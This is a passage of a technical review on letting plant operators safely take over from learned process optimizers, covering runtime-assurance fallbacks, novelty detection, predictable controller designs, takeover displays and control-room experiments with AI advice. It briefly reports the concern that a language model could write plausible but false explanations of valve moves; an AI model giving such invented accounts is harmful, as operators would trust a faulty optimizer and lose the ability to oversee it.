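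A second test simulates the proposed action for one cycle. If the model predicts 119.9 degrees, the optimizer stays in control. This test interferes least, but it relies entirely on the model's prediction.

The third calculates every temperature the column could reach in one cycle. If the prediction could be wrong by 0.2 degrees either way, the range is 119.7 to 120.1, and the baseline takes over.

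All three tests assume that the baseline can act in the next cycle. If the fallback is an operator who needs 15 minutes, the r·T term of the back-off formula is 15 × 0.4 = 6 degrees, so the first test has to switch at 114 degrees. With an automatic baseline, the optimizer can run up to 119.6 degrees.

In the best-known success on a real machine, an automatic system took over from a human pilot rather than a learned optimizer. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit sounded warnings and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the unconscious student couldn't respond. A system that monitors for imminent ground collisions then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. The case supports Bainbridge's point that a fast failure needs an automatic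 response.

Most other tests also involve vehicles or small systems. Phan and colleagues used a ground rover, an artificial pancreas and the pendulum. Hobbs and colleagues mention applications in cars, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft, but none in process plants. Plants have some advantages, since they usually have a conventional controller that can serve as the baseline and minutes rather than milliseconds to run the check. But they have more variables, longer dead times and fewer measurements.

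### Checking the fallback while the plant runs

It is often too hard to prove in advance that a baseline controller is safe everywhere it might be needed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with a check at every step. The baseline takes the optimizer's proposed action and adds a sequence of further actions that should lead to safety. The decision module simulates the whole sequence, including what happens if the last action continues forever. If the result is safe, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first action. If it isn't, or if the calculation takes too long, the module continues with the most recent sequence that passed.

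The system therefore always has a checked plan, even if both controllers are faulty. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the check is correct. In one of their tests, neural networks steering 15 simulated F-16s caused a collision when used alone but kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart under the scheme. The check depends on an accurate model of the system.

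A plant could adapt this for human fallback by simulating the optimizer's next action, then T minutes with no response, and then a written procedure, such as reducing the feed and steam until the column idles safely. The optimizer would keep control only while that procedure still works. Operators could practise a few fixed procedures, but they couldn't learn a new computer-generated plan every minute.

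The recoverable set can also change with current conditions, such as the curves in the path of Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot. Their decision module determines which curves the robot may meet during a recovery and accepts only states that are recoverable on all of them. A plant could do the same with cooling-water temperature, which is easy to predict for the next half hour.

In the researchers' tests, a robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while they deliberately made its main controller steer the wrong way. In simulations based on the same equations as the safety analysis, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was always enough. A simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise needed ten steps. The real robot strayed as far as 11 metres with one step and still had a few violations with ten. Only fifteen steps worked in every configuration. Engineers should therefore set the look-ahead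 with tests on the actual unit rather than rely on theory.

### Leaving the familiar region

The models behind these checks are least reliable in new regions, so a plant also needs a novelty detector, which warns when the optimizer leaves the familiar region. Checking the range of each variable isn't enough, because a combination can be new even if each reading is ordinary. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

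d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x holds the current readings, μ their past averages and S their covariances, which record how the readings vary together. Suppose pressure and reflux have usually risen and fallen together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, d is about 2. If pressure is two above and reflux two below, d is about 9, although each reading is just as far from its average as before.

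A single average of past operating points works poorly for a plant that makes several products or runs differently in summer and winter. Engineers can instead measure how far the current operating point is from the most similar past ones. They should include valve positions and how quickly the valves move in this comparison, because an operating point that depends on constant small corrections can have normal averages.

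The choice of past data matters even more. If engineers regularly update the detector with all recent data, the optimizer's operating points will count as familiar after a few months, even though no operator has held the plant there. The data should come only from periods when the present operators ran the unit by hand or with conventional control.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing down the conditions under which a learned component should work and having the component report a degraded status whenever those conditions don't hold. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test this recommendation. Rosenthal planned to add a learned anomaly detector to his gate but dropped it because he never worked out how to apply what it learned from another simulated plant to his column.

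When the detector raises an alarm, the plant can either bar the optimizer from the new region or make the region familiar to operators. Barring the optimizer is simple, but the familiar region shrinks whenever an experienced operator retires, and the plant loses any profit available outside it. Operators can gain familiarity through a supervised trial, which uses the small, checked steps already described for unvisited operating points, with extra staff present and the option of returning to the old operating point. They hold the unit in the new region under manual control before the optimizer may run there unattended.

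A single trial isn't enough, because the operators on other shifts learn nothing from it and those who took part will forget. Approval of a new operating region should expire unless every shift practises. If the region earns an extra $30,000 a year and the practice costs $50,000, it is better to forbid the region. It is also better to forbid regions where the unit runs away faster than anyone can respond or where a valve's effect reverses.

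### How the protection wears out

A baseline controller may work only near the conditions engineers tuned it for. Rosenthal's PID loops have fixed settings that suit the normal feed rate but not a 20% change in feed. The tuning that worked best for his model-based controller at normal conditions also did badly elsewhere. If the optimizer moves the column to a new region, the decision module may hand control to a baseline that can't stabilize it. Engineers have to test the baseline wherever the optimizer may go, or restrict the optimizer to the region where the baseline works.

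Wear moves the boundary of the recoverable set even if the optimizer keeps the plant at the same operating point. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) notes that safety constraints in process control are often implicit or change over time. If dirt in a heat exchanger reduces the spare cooling in the runaway reactor from 8 degrees to 6, the deadline for a takeover drops from 10.4 minutes to 9.0. A decision module that still uses the figures for a clean exchanger will leave the optimizer in control too long. Engineers can compare valve positions at similar loads every month and recalculate the recoverable set when the positions have shifted.

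People also loosen limits to earn more. If a plant reduces its 10-degree margin by half a degree every quarter, only 4 degrees remain after three years. That covers normal variation but leaves nothing for the takeover. Each reduction looks harmless because the operator needs the extra margin only on the rare day when the optimizer stops. Frequent false alarms also push people to loosen limits, and staff at a working plant would probably soon switch off a gate that blocks harmless moves as often as Rosenthal's does.

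If the calculation behind the margin is recorded, anyone who wants a smaller margin has to show that the variation, the drift rate or the takeover time has fallen. Rosenthal loosened his gate during the evaluation because tiny numerical errors were causing it to reject columns that were exactly on specification. He allowed a tolerance of one millionth, documented the reason and left the limits unchanged.

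## Training a controller whose actions operators can predict

The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI couldn't tell its clever moves from its faulty ones. Telling them apart is easier if the controller usually does what operators expect. In simulations, controllers with a simple, familiar structure have often matched or outperformed unconstrained neural networks. But even an operator who can predict every move may be unable to recover the plant from the state those moves leave it in.

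### Predictable and legible moves

A robot's motion is predictable if someone who knows its goal can guess how it will move, and legible if someone who sees it move can work out the goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa defined both properties mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) and found in experiments that they can conflict.

Suppose a distillation column is slightly too hot and the operator knows the controller has to cool it. The operator expects the steam valve to close a little, so that move is predictable. Now suppose the operator doesn't know whether the controller is saving steam or avoiding flooding. Closing the steam valve fits both aims. If the controller also cuts the feed, it is probably avoiding flooding, so the two moves together are more legible than closing the valve alone.

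An example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Suppose the operator expects a controller that is avoiding flooding to cut only the steam 60% of the time, and both steam and feed 30% of the time. For a controller that is saving steam, the figures are 60% and 5%. If the operator initially considers both aims equally likely, a cut in steam alone leaves the odds even, while a cut in both raises the probability of flood avoidance to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. But an operator who already knew the controller was avoiding flooding would have considered the cut in both only half as likely as the cut in steam alone. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures predictability as the average logarithm of the probabilities that an operator who knows the aim would assign to the controller's actions. Here it falls from −0.51 for the cut in steam alone to −1.20 for the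 cut in both.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerated robot motion helped novices recognize the goal up to a point, beyond which it confused them. In a plant, exaggeration also costs money, because an unnecessary cut in feed reduces production. Showing the controller's current aim on a screen is cheaper, so predictability is probably the more useful property to train for.

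### Smaller and fewer moves

If training penalizes only the error, a controller may learn to slam its valves from one extreme to the other, since large moves cost nothing. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on the change in valve position, Δu:

cost = e² + r · (Δu)²

The penalty for a move is r times the square of its size, which makes moves smaller but can make them more frequent. One move of 10 points has a penalty of 100r, while ten moves of 1 point have a total penalty of 10r. An operator who used to move a valve every 15 minutes may find constant small adjustments harder to follow than one deliberate step. Engineers can discourage these small adjustments by adding a fixed penalty c to every move, whatever its size. The single large move then has the lower total penalty whenever c is more than 10r.

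A controller that moves less also corrects disturbances more slowly, so the plant varies more and needs a larger back-off. Small moves aren't necessarily predictable either, because three valves can drift slowly into a combination nobody expected.

### PID control inside the learned policy

A learning program can also tune a PID controller instead of moving the valve directly. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Lawrence and colleagues in which the policy is a PID controller and learning changes only its constants. This controller can run on the plant's existing PID hardware, and operators have an ordinary PID loop once the tuning is finished.

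Bloor and colleagues let a neural network keep changing the controllers' constants while the plant runs. In their simulated reactor, an ingredient A turns into the product B, and B turns into an unwanted C. Every 12.5 seconds, the network uses the reactor's recent history to set the constants for two PID controllers. One adjusts the temperature of the cooling jacket to control the concentration of B, and the other adjusts the inflow to control the volume. For comparison, the researchers trained a larger network that set the jacket temperature and the inflow directly.

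Bloor and colleagues then tested the controllers on a series of target concentrations that included one lower than any in training. The policy with PID inside scored −1.33, a PID controller with fixed constants −1.77 and the free network −2.08, where closer to zero is better. They concede that the advantage over fixed PID is marginal and may come from how they tuned it. The policy with PID inside also did better than the free network after an unmeasured change in the feed (−1.38 against −1.76), because a PID controller reacts to the error whatever caused it.

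This policy is less predictable than its structure suggests. With fixed constants, an operator who sees a growing error usually knows which way the valve will move. Here the network could pick new constants every 12.5 seconds, and one of them could range from −5 to 25, so the network could reverse the valve's direction. Narrowing that range and limiting how fast the constants change would make the policy somewhat more predictable, but would also restrict what the network can correct.

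### Letting the program fill in a recipe

Many plants make products in batches by following an operating recipe, a list of steps such as "feed until the tank is full, then wait an hour". In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) kept the steps and let reinforcement learning choose the numbers in them. They simulated an industrial reactor that turns a monomer into a polymer. Its recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, how to tune the temperature controller and when to end a phase.

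They compared the learned recipes with three alternatives on 50 simulated batches. The first was the same recipe with fixed, manually tuned numbers. The second was reinforcement learning without a recipe, which set the feed and the water temperatures directly. The third was a model predictive controller with a perfect model of the reactor, used to estimate the best possible performance.

The learned recipes finished more than an hour sooner on average than the manually tuned one, and they violated no constraints. The model predictive controller was faster still. With free reinforcement learning, 230 of the 288 trained policies failed to complete all 50 batches within five hours each, and only two of the remaining 58 broke constraints in less than 5% of the recorded states. The better of those two broke them in 1.54% of states and was slower than the manual recipe.

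Fifty batches without a violation are encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about one batch in 17. The policies improved little after about 40,000 training iterations. If each iteration sets one number, that is some 2,900 batches, or about a year of nonstop production at three hours a batch, so a plant would need a good simulator for training. Brandner and Lucia argue that free reinforcement learning needs far more data, but they show learning curves only for the recipes.

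The recipe's main advantage for operators is that the program sets all the numbers for a phase before that phase begins. An operator could read the plan, compare it with the last batch and object before it takes effect. A controller that chooses a new valve position every minute leaves no time for this.

### Learning the settings and leaving control to PID

In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) use learning only to find good settings and then let a PID controller run the process. They tested this on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with common difficulties of industrial control, such as delayed effects. It has three controls: velocity, gain and shift. The task was to raise the output from 50 to 70 and hold it there while keeping energy use and wear low.

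Gu and colleagues trained each of three learning algorithms 50 times. In the best runs of one algorithm, TD3, the policy kept the gain action at −1 and the shift action at +1 and used velocity to control the output. They then fixed gain and shift at these values and retuned a PID controller to adjust velocity.

| Controller | Total reward (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| PID, with gain and shift at neutral | −291.56 |
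| Best TD3 policy | −204.92 |
| PID, with the learned gain and shift | −203.46 |

The hybrid matched the best learned policy and cut the total penalty by 30% compared with the plain PID controller. It was also more reliable than TD3 alone, which either solved the task or failed badly, depending on the training run. One failed policy drove the output to 100.

All of the researchers work for Liveline Technologies, the industrial AI company that funded the project. Their discovery may be less significant than it looks. The values −1 and +1 are the ends of the permitted range. In the original simulation, described in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (2017), an action changes a setting rather than fixing its value. Each setting must stay between 0 and 100, according to *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (2017). If the same holds in the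 2026 version, the policy ran gain down to its minimum and shift up to its maximum. Trying the four combinations of extremes would have found these settings without any learning. The original simulation also behaves very differently under different loads, so constants that suit one load may not suit another.

### Trees and formulas

Engineers can also train an unconstrained network and then fit a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to its decisions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the column is above 95 degrees, and each path through them ends in a valve position. An operator can follow a small tree by hand, but the valve jumps whenever a reading crosses a threshold. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this jumping in a tree fitted to a network that balances a pole. The network holds the pole upright,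 while the tree lets it swing within bounds and switches the force back and forth. In a plant, such a controller would be easy to predict but would wear out the valves.

A decision tree makes smoother moves when each path ends in a formula rather than a constant. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (Mitrai, 2025) fitted a tree with formulas to a model predictive controller, rather than to a network, for a simulated reactor. The tree takes one concentration as input and sets one flow. With three thresholds, its flow differed from the original controller's by 0.06 litres per minute on average, for flows of up to about 75. A tree of the same depth with constants differed by 1.87 litres per minute. Mitrai reports that the reactor performed about as well under the tree with formulas as under the original controller.

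However, the formulas are hard to read. When x is above 0.69, the right flow is always 75 litres per minute. The tree's formula for this range is

71.983 + 1.088eˣ − 0.407x²eˣ + 0.421xe^(1/x)

This stays almost exactly at 75 throughout the range, but nobody could see that at a glance without a graph. Graphs work well for a controller with one measurement, but much less well for one with a dozen.

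Fitting a tree to a finished network can also lose a lot of what the network learned. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) avoids this by training the tree directly. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) reports that trees trained directly can compete with trees that imitate a network. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein and Udluft, 2017) reports better results from searching for good formulas directly than from imitating an existing policy on three test problems, including the Industrial Benchmark.

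The simple version also has to be the one that runs the plant. If the network stays in control and the tree only describes it, the tree may be wrong in the unusual states where an operator most needs it.

### What predictability costs

The policies with PID inside, the learned recipes and the hybrid all did at least as well as unconstrained reinforcement learning, because the unconstrained policies were harder to train. A large enough network could copy any of these structured controllers, so the best unconstrained policy must be at least as good as they are. Requiring a controller to be predictable can therefore still limit its performance.

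Comparing a predictable controller with the best available one gives a better measure of the performance lost. The learned recipes were slower than model predictive control, and the tree with constants was much less accurate than the one with formulas. The recipes' disadvantage is probably smaller in a real plant, where no controller has a perfect model.

Some gains don't require moves that would surprise an operator. In the hybrid, the whole improvement over plain PID came from two constant settings and a retuned loop. The recipes saved an hour with 14 numbers per batch. An operator could enter any of these by hand. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller moves two valves at once, in ways that staff say no human would think of, and some of the steam saving may depend on this coordination. Engineers could test this by simplifying the policy in a simulator, for example by tying one valve to the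 other in a fixed ratio, and measuring how much of the saving remains. Neither ENEOS Materials nor Yokogawa appears to have published such a test.

A structured controller may be the better choice for a plant even if it earns less than the optimizer. In the earlier back-off example, each minute of takeover time cost $16,000 a year. If operators can take over from a structured controller two minutes sooner because they understand what it was doing, the smaller back-off is worth $32,000 a year. That would justify giving up $30,000 of the optimizer's profit.

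### Predictable moves into an unrecoverable state

A controller with a simple rule can still take the plant to a state that no operator knows how to handle. Bloor and colleagues found an example when they raised the target for B to 0.88 moles per cubic metre, near the most their reactor can make. When the jacket is hotter than 390 K, the reaction that destroys B speeds up, and beyond a certain point more heat means less product. The fixed PID controller and the policy with PID inside both became unstable because they kept responding as if more heat would produce more B. The policy's network could have set a smaller or even negative constant, but its training had not included this region. After the researchers added it, the policy reduced the constant and kept the reactor stable.

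A fixed PID controller is about as predictable as a controller can be. An operator could have predicted each of its moves as the reactor became unstable, and might well have made the same moves by hand.

The hybrid has a similar weakness. Its two constant settings are easy to remember, but if they really are at their limits, an operator who takes over can move each of those controls in only one direction. The plant may also be at an operating point where nobody has run it before.

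Conversely, an optimizer may make fast, baffling valve moves while the column stays at a familiar operating point with wide margins. An operator who switches the optimizer off in that state has plenty of time to stabilize the column, provided the column doesn't depend on those moves.

A takeover succeeds only if the takeover time T is shorter than t*, the time until the plant can no longer be saved. A predictable controller can reduce T, because operators notice an odd move sooner and spend less time working out what the controller was doing, but it doesn't lengthen t*, which depends on the operating point and the spare control capacity. In a reactor that can run away as fast as Bo and colleagues' does, an operator who understands the controller perfectly would still be too late if they were looking at another screen.

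An operator who can predict the controller's actions may still be unable to predict how the plant will respond, and only the ability to predict the plant is useful after a takeover. For example, the operator may know that the controller is about to cut the steam by two points but not how far the temperature will fall at an unfamiliar pressure.

### Whether operators can predict a controller

No published experiment appears to have measured how well operators predict the moves of a process controller. Bloor and colleagues call their controller interpretable because of its structure, as do Brandner and Lucia, but neither group tested this on people. Dragan and Srinivasa did study people, but they were novices watching robots. The phone calls at Yokkaichi are closer evidence, and they suggest that even experienced operators found some moves hard to predict.

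Researchers could test predictability with a fairly simple experiment. They could pause a recording of the plant and ask operators how likely each valve is to open, close or stay put in the next five minutes. The recordings would have to include plenty of disturbances, because if a valve moves in only one interval out of ten, someone who always answers "no change" is right 90% of the time without understanding anything. To test legibility, researchers could show operators five minutes of valve moves and ask which of several aims the controller was pursuing. Running both tests with the same operators, on a free policy and a structured one for the same column, would show whether a familiar structure helps operators as much as its designers assume.

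## Displays that explain what the controller is doing

An operator who can't predict an optimizer's moves may still be able to take over if the display shows the plant's current state and what the plant will do next. Most published explanation methods instead explain why the controller made a particular move. That can help an operator judge whether the controller is faulty, but it is less useful once they have switched it off.

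### What the operator needs to see

Someone who is about to take over a distillation column needs answers to five questions:

- Which constraints is the column running against?
- Where is the optimizer taking it?
- How many minutes away is each limit?
- Which valve moves are holding the column in place?
- What happens if the optimizer stops now?

An operator can answer few of these questions from an ordinary trend screen. Suppose the pressure drop has stayed at 97 units for an hour and the column floods at 100. The column looks safe on the screen because the optimizer has kept the pressure drop steady by cutting the steam as the feed slowly rose. If the optimizer stops and the steam valve stays where it is, the pressure drop rises by 0.25 units a minute and the column floods after 12 minutes.

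The display therefore has to calculate the remaining time from a simulation in which the valves stay put, not from the current trend. (If the optimizer only writes setpoints, the simulation should keep the PID loops running.) With invented figures, the main part of the display could look like this:

| Quantity | Now | Limit | If the optimizer stops now | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure drop | 97 | 100 | rises 0.25 per minute | 12 min |
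| Product purity | 99.6% | 99.5% | falls 0.004 points per minute | 25 min |
| Bottom level | 60% | 85% | rises 0.5 points per minute | 50 min |

The display should show the shortest time at the top, next to the time needed for a takeover. In the earlier example, a typical takeover with one correction took 14.5 minutes, so a typical operator could no longer recover this column by hand.

Beside the table, the display could show how far each valve can still move, since a valve that is almost fully open is a constraint too. It could also show the optimizer's current targets and how often it has moved each valve in the past hour. For each valve, a simulation could show what would happen if only that valve were held in place. If holding the reflux valve changes little but holding the steam valve floods the column, the operator knows to deal with the steam first.

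The display's forecasts depend on a model that may be wrong at unfamiliar operating points. If the drift could be between 0.15 and 0.375 units a minute, the display should show 8 to 20 minutes, and the operator should plan for 8. Comparing old forecasts with what happened is a useful check, but it mostly tests the model while the optimizer is in control, so a model can pass and still be wrong about what happens without the optimizer.

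### Explaining a single move

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides a controller's output among its inputs. Suppose a controller sets the steam valve, in percent, by this rule:

steam = 60 − 2 · (T − 100) − 3 · (D − 94)

Here T is the bottom temperature and D is the pressure drop. At the reference values of 100 degrees and 94 units, the valve is 60% open. Now the temperature is 101 and the pressure drop is 97, so the valve is 49% open. SHAP attributes −2 points to the temperature and −9 to the pressure drop, which together make up the 11-point decrease.

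In a neural network, one input can change the effect of another. Suppose a controller cuts the steam by 10 points only when the feed and the pressure drop are both high. SHAP changes the inputs from their reference values to their current ones in every possible order and averages the effect of each. If the feed changes first, the steam stays the same until the pressure drop changes too, so SHAP attributes the whole cut to the pressure drop. In the other order, it attributes the whole cut to the feed. The average is −5 points for each input.

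The choice of reference matters a lot for a takeover. If engineers take it from the optimizer's own recent data, the usual pressure drop may be 97 instead of 94. SHAP then attributes nothing to the pressure drop, even though being close to flooding is the main reason the steam is lower than operators would expect. A reference from the familiar region would show operators how the optimizer's setting differs from what they know.

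Sensitivity analysis measures how much the action would change if one measurement changed slightly. In the same rule, one more unit of pressure drop cuts the steam by 3 points, so an operator can anticipate the next move. If another rule stops the steam from going below 49%, the sensitivity to a further rise is zero, although SHAP still attributes −9 points to the pressure drop. A sensitivity that falls to zero can therefore warn the operator that the optimizer has reached a limit and can't respond further.

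In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP and sensitivity analysis to a learned controller for compressed air. They trained it on a simulator of three 30-kilowatt compressors, fitted to about two weeks of data from a tool factory. On one representative day of factory data, the controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one. Both methods ranked system pressure as the most important input, usually followed by the forecast of air demand for the next five seconds, as an engineer would expect of a sensible controller.

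The researchers also applied SHAP to a controller trained for only five rounds. SHAP ranked one compressor's own load as the most important input, ahead of the pressure. Bezold and colleagues conclude that such explanations are informative only if the controller is already reasonably good. This is a serious limitation for takeovers, because operators most need an explanation when they doubt the controller. A change from the usual ranking might reveal a fault, but the researchers did not test this.

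The SHAP values in the study also explain the sum of all the compressors' outputs. On a column, opening the steam valve by 5 points and closing the reflux valve by 5 would leave such a sum unchanged, so the display needs a separate explanation for each valve. The researchers judged whether the explanations made physical sense and reported no test with operators.

### Simulating what would have happened

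A counterfactual explanation compares what happened with what would have happened after a different action. Suppose the optimizer cut the steam from 52% to 49% ten minutes ago. The program restarts a simulation from the column's state at that time and keeps the steam at 52%. In the simulation, the pressure drop reaches 99.5 instead of 97. The operator can see that the cut kept the column away from flooding, even if it looked odd at the time.

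An expected-outcome explanation comes from running the simulation forward with the optimizer still in control. It might show that the pressure drop will settle at 98.5 and the steam at 44.5%, so the operator can see that the column will soon have even less margin than it has now.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined SHAP with both kinds of simulation in *TalkToAgent*, which lets users ask for them in plain language. They tested it on a standard simulated process in which two pumps feed four connected tanks and a learned controller has to hold the levels in the lower two. Each pump feeds more than one tank, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

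In one example, the level in a lower tank moved away from its new target before approaching it, which an operator might reasonably take for a fault. The researchers simulated what would happen if the controller did the opposite. The level moved the wrong way less, but control of the other lower tank got worse, as did control overall. An explanation like this might have answered some of the questions in the phone calls at Yokkaichi.

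These simulations need some changes to be useful for a takeover. In Kim and colleagues' action plots, the alternative lasts 200 seconds before the learned controller resumes control. An operator needs to know what happens if it doesn't resume. The program can also replace the learned controller with another rule, such as one that only switches a pump on and off. A plant could use this feature to simulate the operator's takeover procedure from the current state, including a realistic delay before the first move.

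The expected-outcome tool divides the controller's predicted score by objective and by time. Such scores usually give later events less weight. Here, each 20-second step counts 10% less than the one before, so an event ten minutes ahead has about 4% of the weight of one happening now. A slow takeover may last half an hour, and by then the weight is almost zero. Operators would learn more from a plot of the predicted temperatures and levels.

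The table shows which method answers each of the operator's questions.

| Question | Best source of an answer |
|---|---|
| Which constraints are active? | Readings and valve positions compared with their limits |
| Where is the optimizer heading? | Expected outcome with the optimizer in control |
| How many minutes away is each limit? | Simulation with all valves held |
| Which moves hold the plant in place? | Counterfactual with one valve held at a time |
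| What happens if the optimizer stops now? | Simulation with all valves held, or with the actual fallback |
| Why did it make this move? | SHAP, sensitivity or a counterfactual |

SHAP and sensitivity analysis appear only in the last row, which wasn't on the original list. They describe the controller, while the other rows mostly concern the plant. The question in that row still matters before a takeover, when the operator has to decide whether to switch the optimizer off.

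### Explanations in plain language

TalkToAgent uses a large language model to choose a tool for each question and describe the result. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it chose the right tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions when the model was given a few examples, and for 96.6% without examples. The smallest model scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. These figures don't measure whether the explanations were correct or whether anyone understood them. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and describe no test with operators.

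Most of the mistakes involved questions about changing the controller's general behaviour, such as a request to "keep the same action". Kim and colleagues point out that another tool could also have answered these. But an operator asks nearly the same question before a takeover, so a plant should provide a fixed button for it and not rely on a language model to interpret it. Kim and colleagues cite *Resilience-based explainable reinforcement learning in chemical process safety* by Szatmári and colleagues (2024) as earlier work on explaining learned controllers in process control.

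Claussen of AspenTech said in 2026 that a language model alone would invent an explanation. AspenTech sells software for controlling and optimizing plants, so it benefits if customers believe that a language model isn't enough. The concern is still reasonable, because a language model that sees only the valve positions can write a plausible but false explanation of them. In TalkToAgent, separate programs calculate the results, and the language model mainly explains charts of them. The model could still misread a chart, so the display should show the numbers next to the text.

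Ashcraft of the chemical company Dow said in the same year that operators are obliged to switch off what they cannot explain. If plants follow this rule, explanations affect how often operators take over, as well as how well the takeovers go. Operators will probably find an optimizer hardest to explain when it runs the plant under unfamiliar conditions or makes fast, coordinated moves. Switching it off is also most dangerous then. A plant with this rule needs a safe way to switch the optimizer off, such as handing control to a conventional controller first.

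A convincing but wrong explanation would lead operators to leave a faulty optimizer on. Many of the students Manzey tested accepted a wrong diagnosis, and adding a fluent explanation probably wouldn't have made them more critical.

### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The best evidence from people in a control room comes from experiments in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups. The first group had paper procedures and an alarm list that did not show which alarms were critical. The second had paper procedures and alarms ranked by priority. The third had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had on-screen procedures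 and advice from an AI system.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared 25 people who received advice from an AI system with 23 who did not. The system used a probabilistic model of the plant to detect a fault, forecast the next ten minutes and recommend a range for each setting. A learned agent then proposed an exact value, which the system used only if it fell within the range. For example, the recommended range for nitrogen flow was 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the agent chose 5.6.

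Each participant worked through three scenarios. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start. In the third, a temperature controller failed, and the participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while many alarms sounded. The table shows the average times, apparently in seconds, for 21 people in each group.

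| Scenario | First action, no AI | First action, with AI | Last action, no AI | Last action, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The advice clearly helped people start sooner in the two simpler scenarios. In the first, those with advice started 169 seconds sooner but finished only 80 seconds sooner, and the difference in finishing time was not statistically significant. They took longer to find the right setting after switching to manual. As with drivers, the time of the first input makes the takeover look better than it was. In the third scenario, none of the differences was significant.

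However, people with AI advice scored significantly lower overall on awareness of the situation. The researchers measured this by asking participants during each scenario what was happening, what they intended to do and what they expected to change. The group with AI advice rated their own awareness about as highly as the other group did, so they may not have noticed that they understood less. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this group relied too much on the advice, while people who worked through the procedures learned more about the situation.

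Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured it. Amazu and colleagues report that the group with AI advice answered some questions about the advice. These participants could also get their first question as early as the second minute, while many others got theirs around the sixth. People who have had four minutes less to look at a fault may know less about it, with or without AI advice.

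Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, appear to have studied the same participants, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the result. They also found lower awareness with AI advice, although they claim in their abstract and conclusion that it increased. Among people with the advice, those who found it easier to understand tended to be more aware of the situation. This is the closest the experiments come to showing that explanations help, but more aware people may find the advice easier to understand. Abbas and colleagues don't mention this correlation among those that stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests.

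The claim that the advice reduced workload is also weaker than the papers suggest. Participants with AI advice reported less frustration, but their overall workload ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports a later analysis of 41 participants. Those with the advice had smaller pupils (p = 0.003), which usually indicates less mental effort, but pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils also respond to light, and the two groups were looking at different screens.

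### When people can't follow the advice

In the third scenario, the learned agent recommended constant, abrupt changes to the cooling temperature. Abbas and colleagues found that participants had trouble following them precisely while alarms were sounding. A display that shows exactly what a learned controller would do is useless if a person can't make those moves fast enough. A person also can't hold a plant at an operating point that is stable only under rapid automatic correction. In these cases, the display should recommend a slower procedure that brings the plant to a stable state, even if the learned controller would do better by keeping the plant where it is.

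Participants also had guidance from both the AI and the on-screen procedures. Many preferred the procedures and used the AI only when short of time. When the two seemed to conflict, participants became confused and some stopped using the AI. A takeover display should therefore show the operator's procedure and the simulated forecast on the same screen and use the same names for valves and alarms in both.

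Other errors occurred when some participants made the recommended move, saw no immediate result, assumed it hadn't worked and tried something else. In a slow plant, this can turn a good correction into an excessive one. Amazu and colleagues recommend clear feedback and exact waiting times. On the column, the display could show that the pressure drop should stop rising within eight minutes and warn the operator if it doesn't. One participant also pressed the emergency shutdown by mistake because it was the same colour as the button that closed a window.

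Amazu and colleagues suggest hiding the AI's advice until the operator asks for it, so that operators think for themselves first. This may preserve their awareness when there is plenty of time, but it could waste minutes they need in a fast takeover. The forecast of what happens if the optimizer stops should always be visible, since it describes the plant and leaves the decision to the operator. Advice on what to do could stay hidden until the operator asks for it or time runs short.

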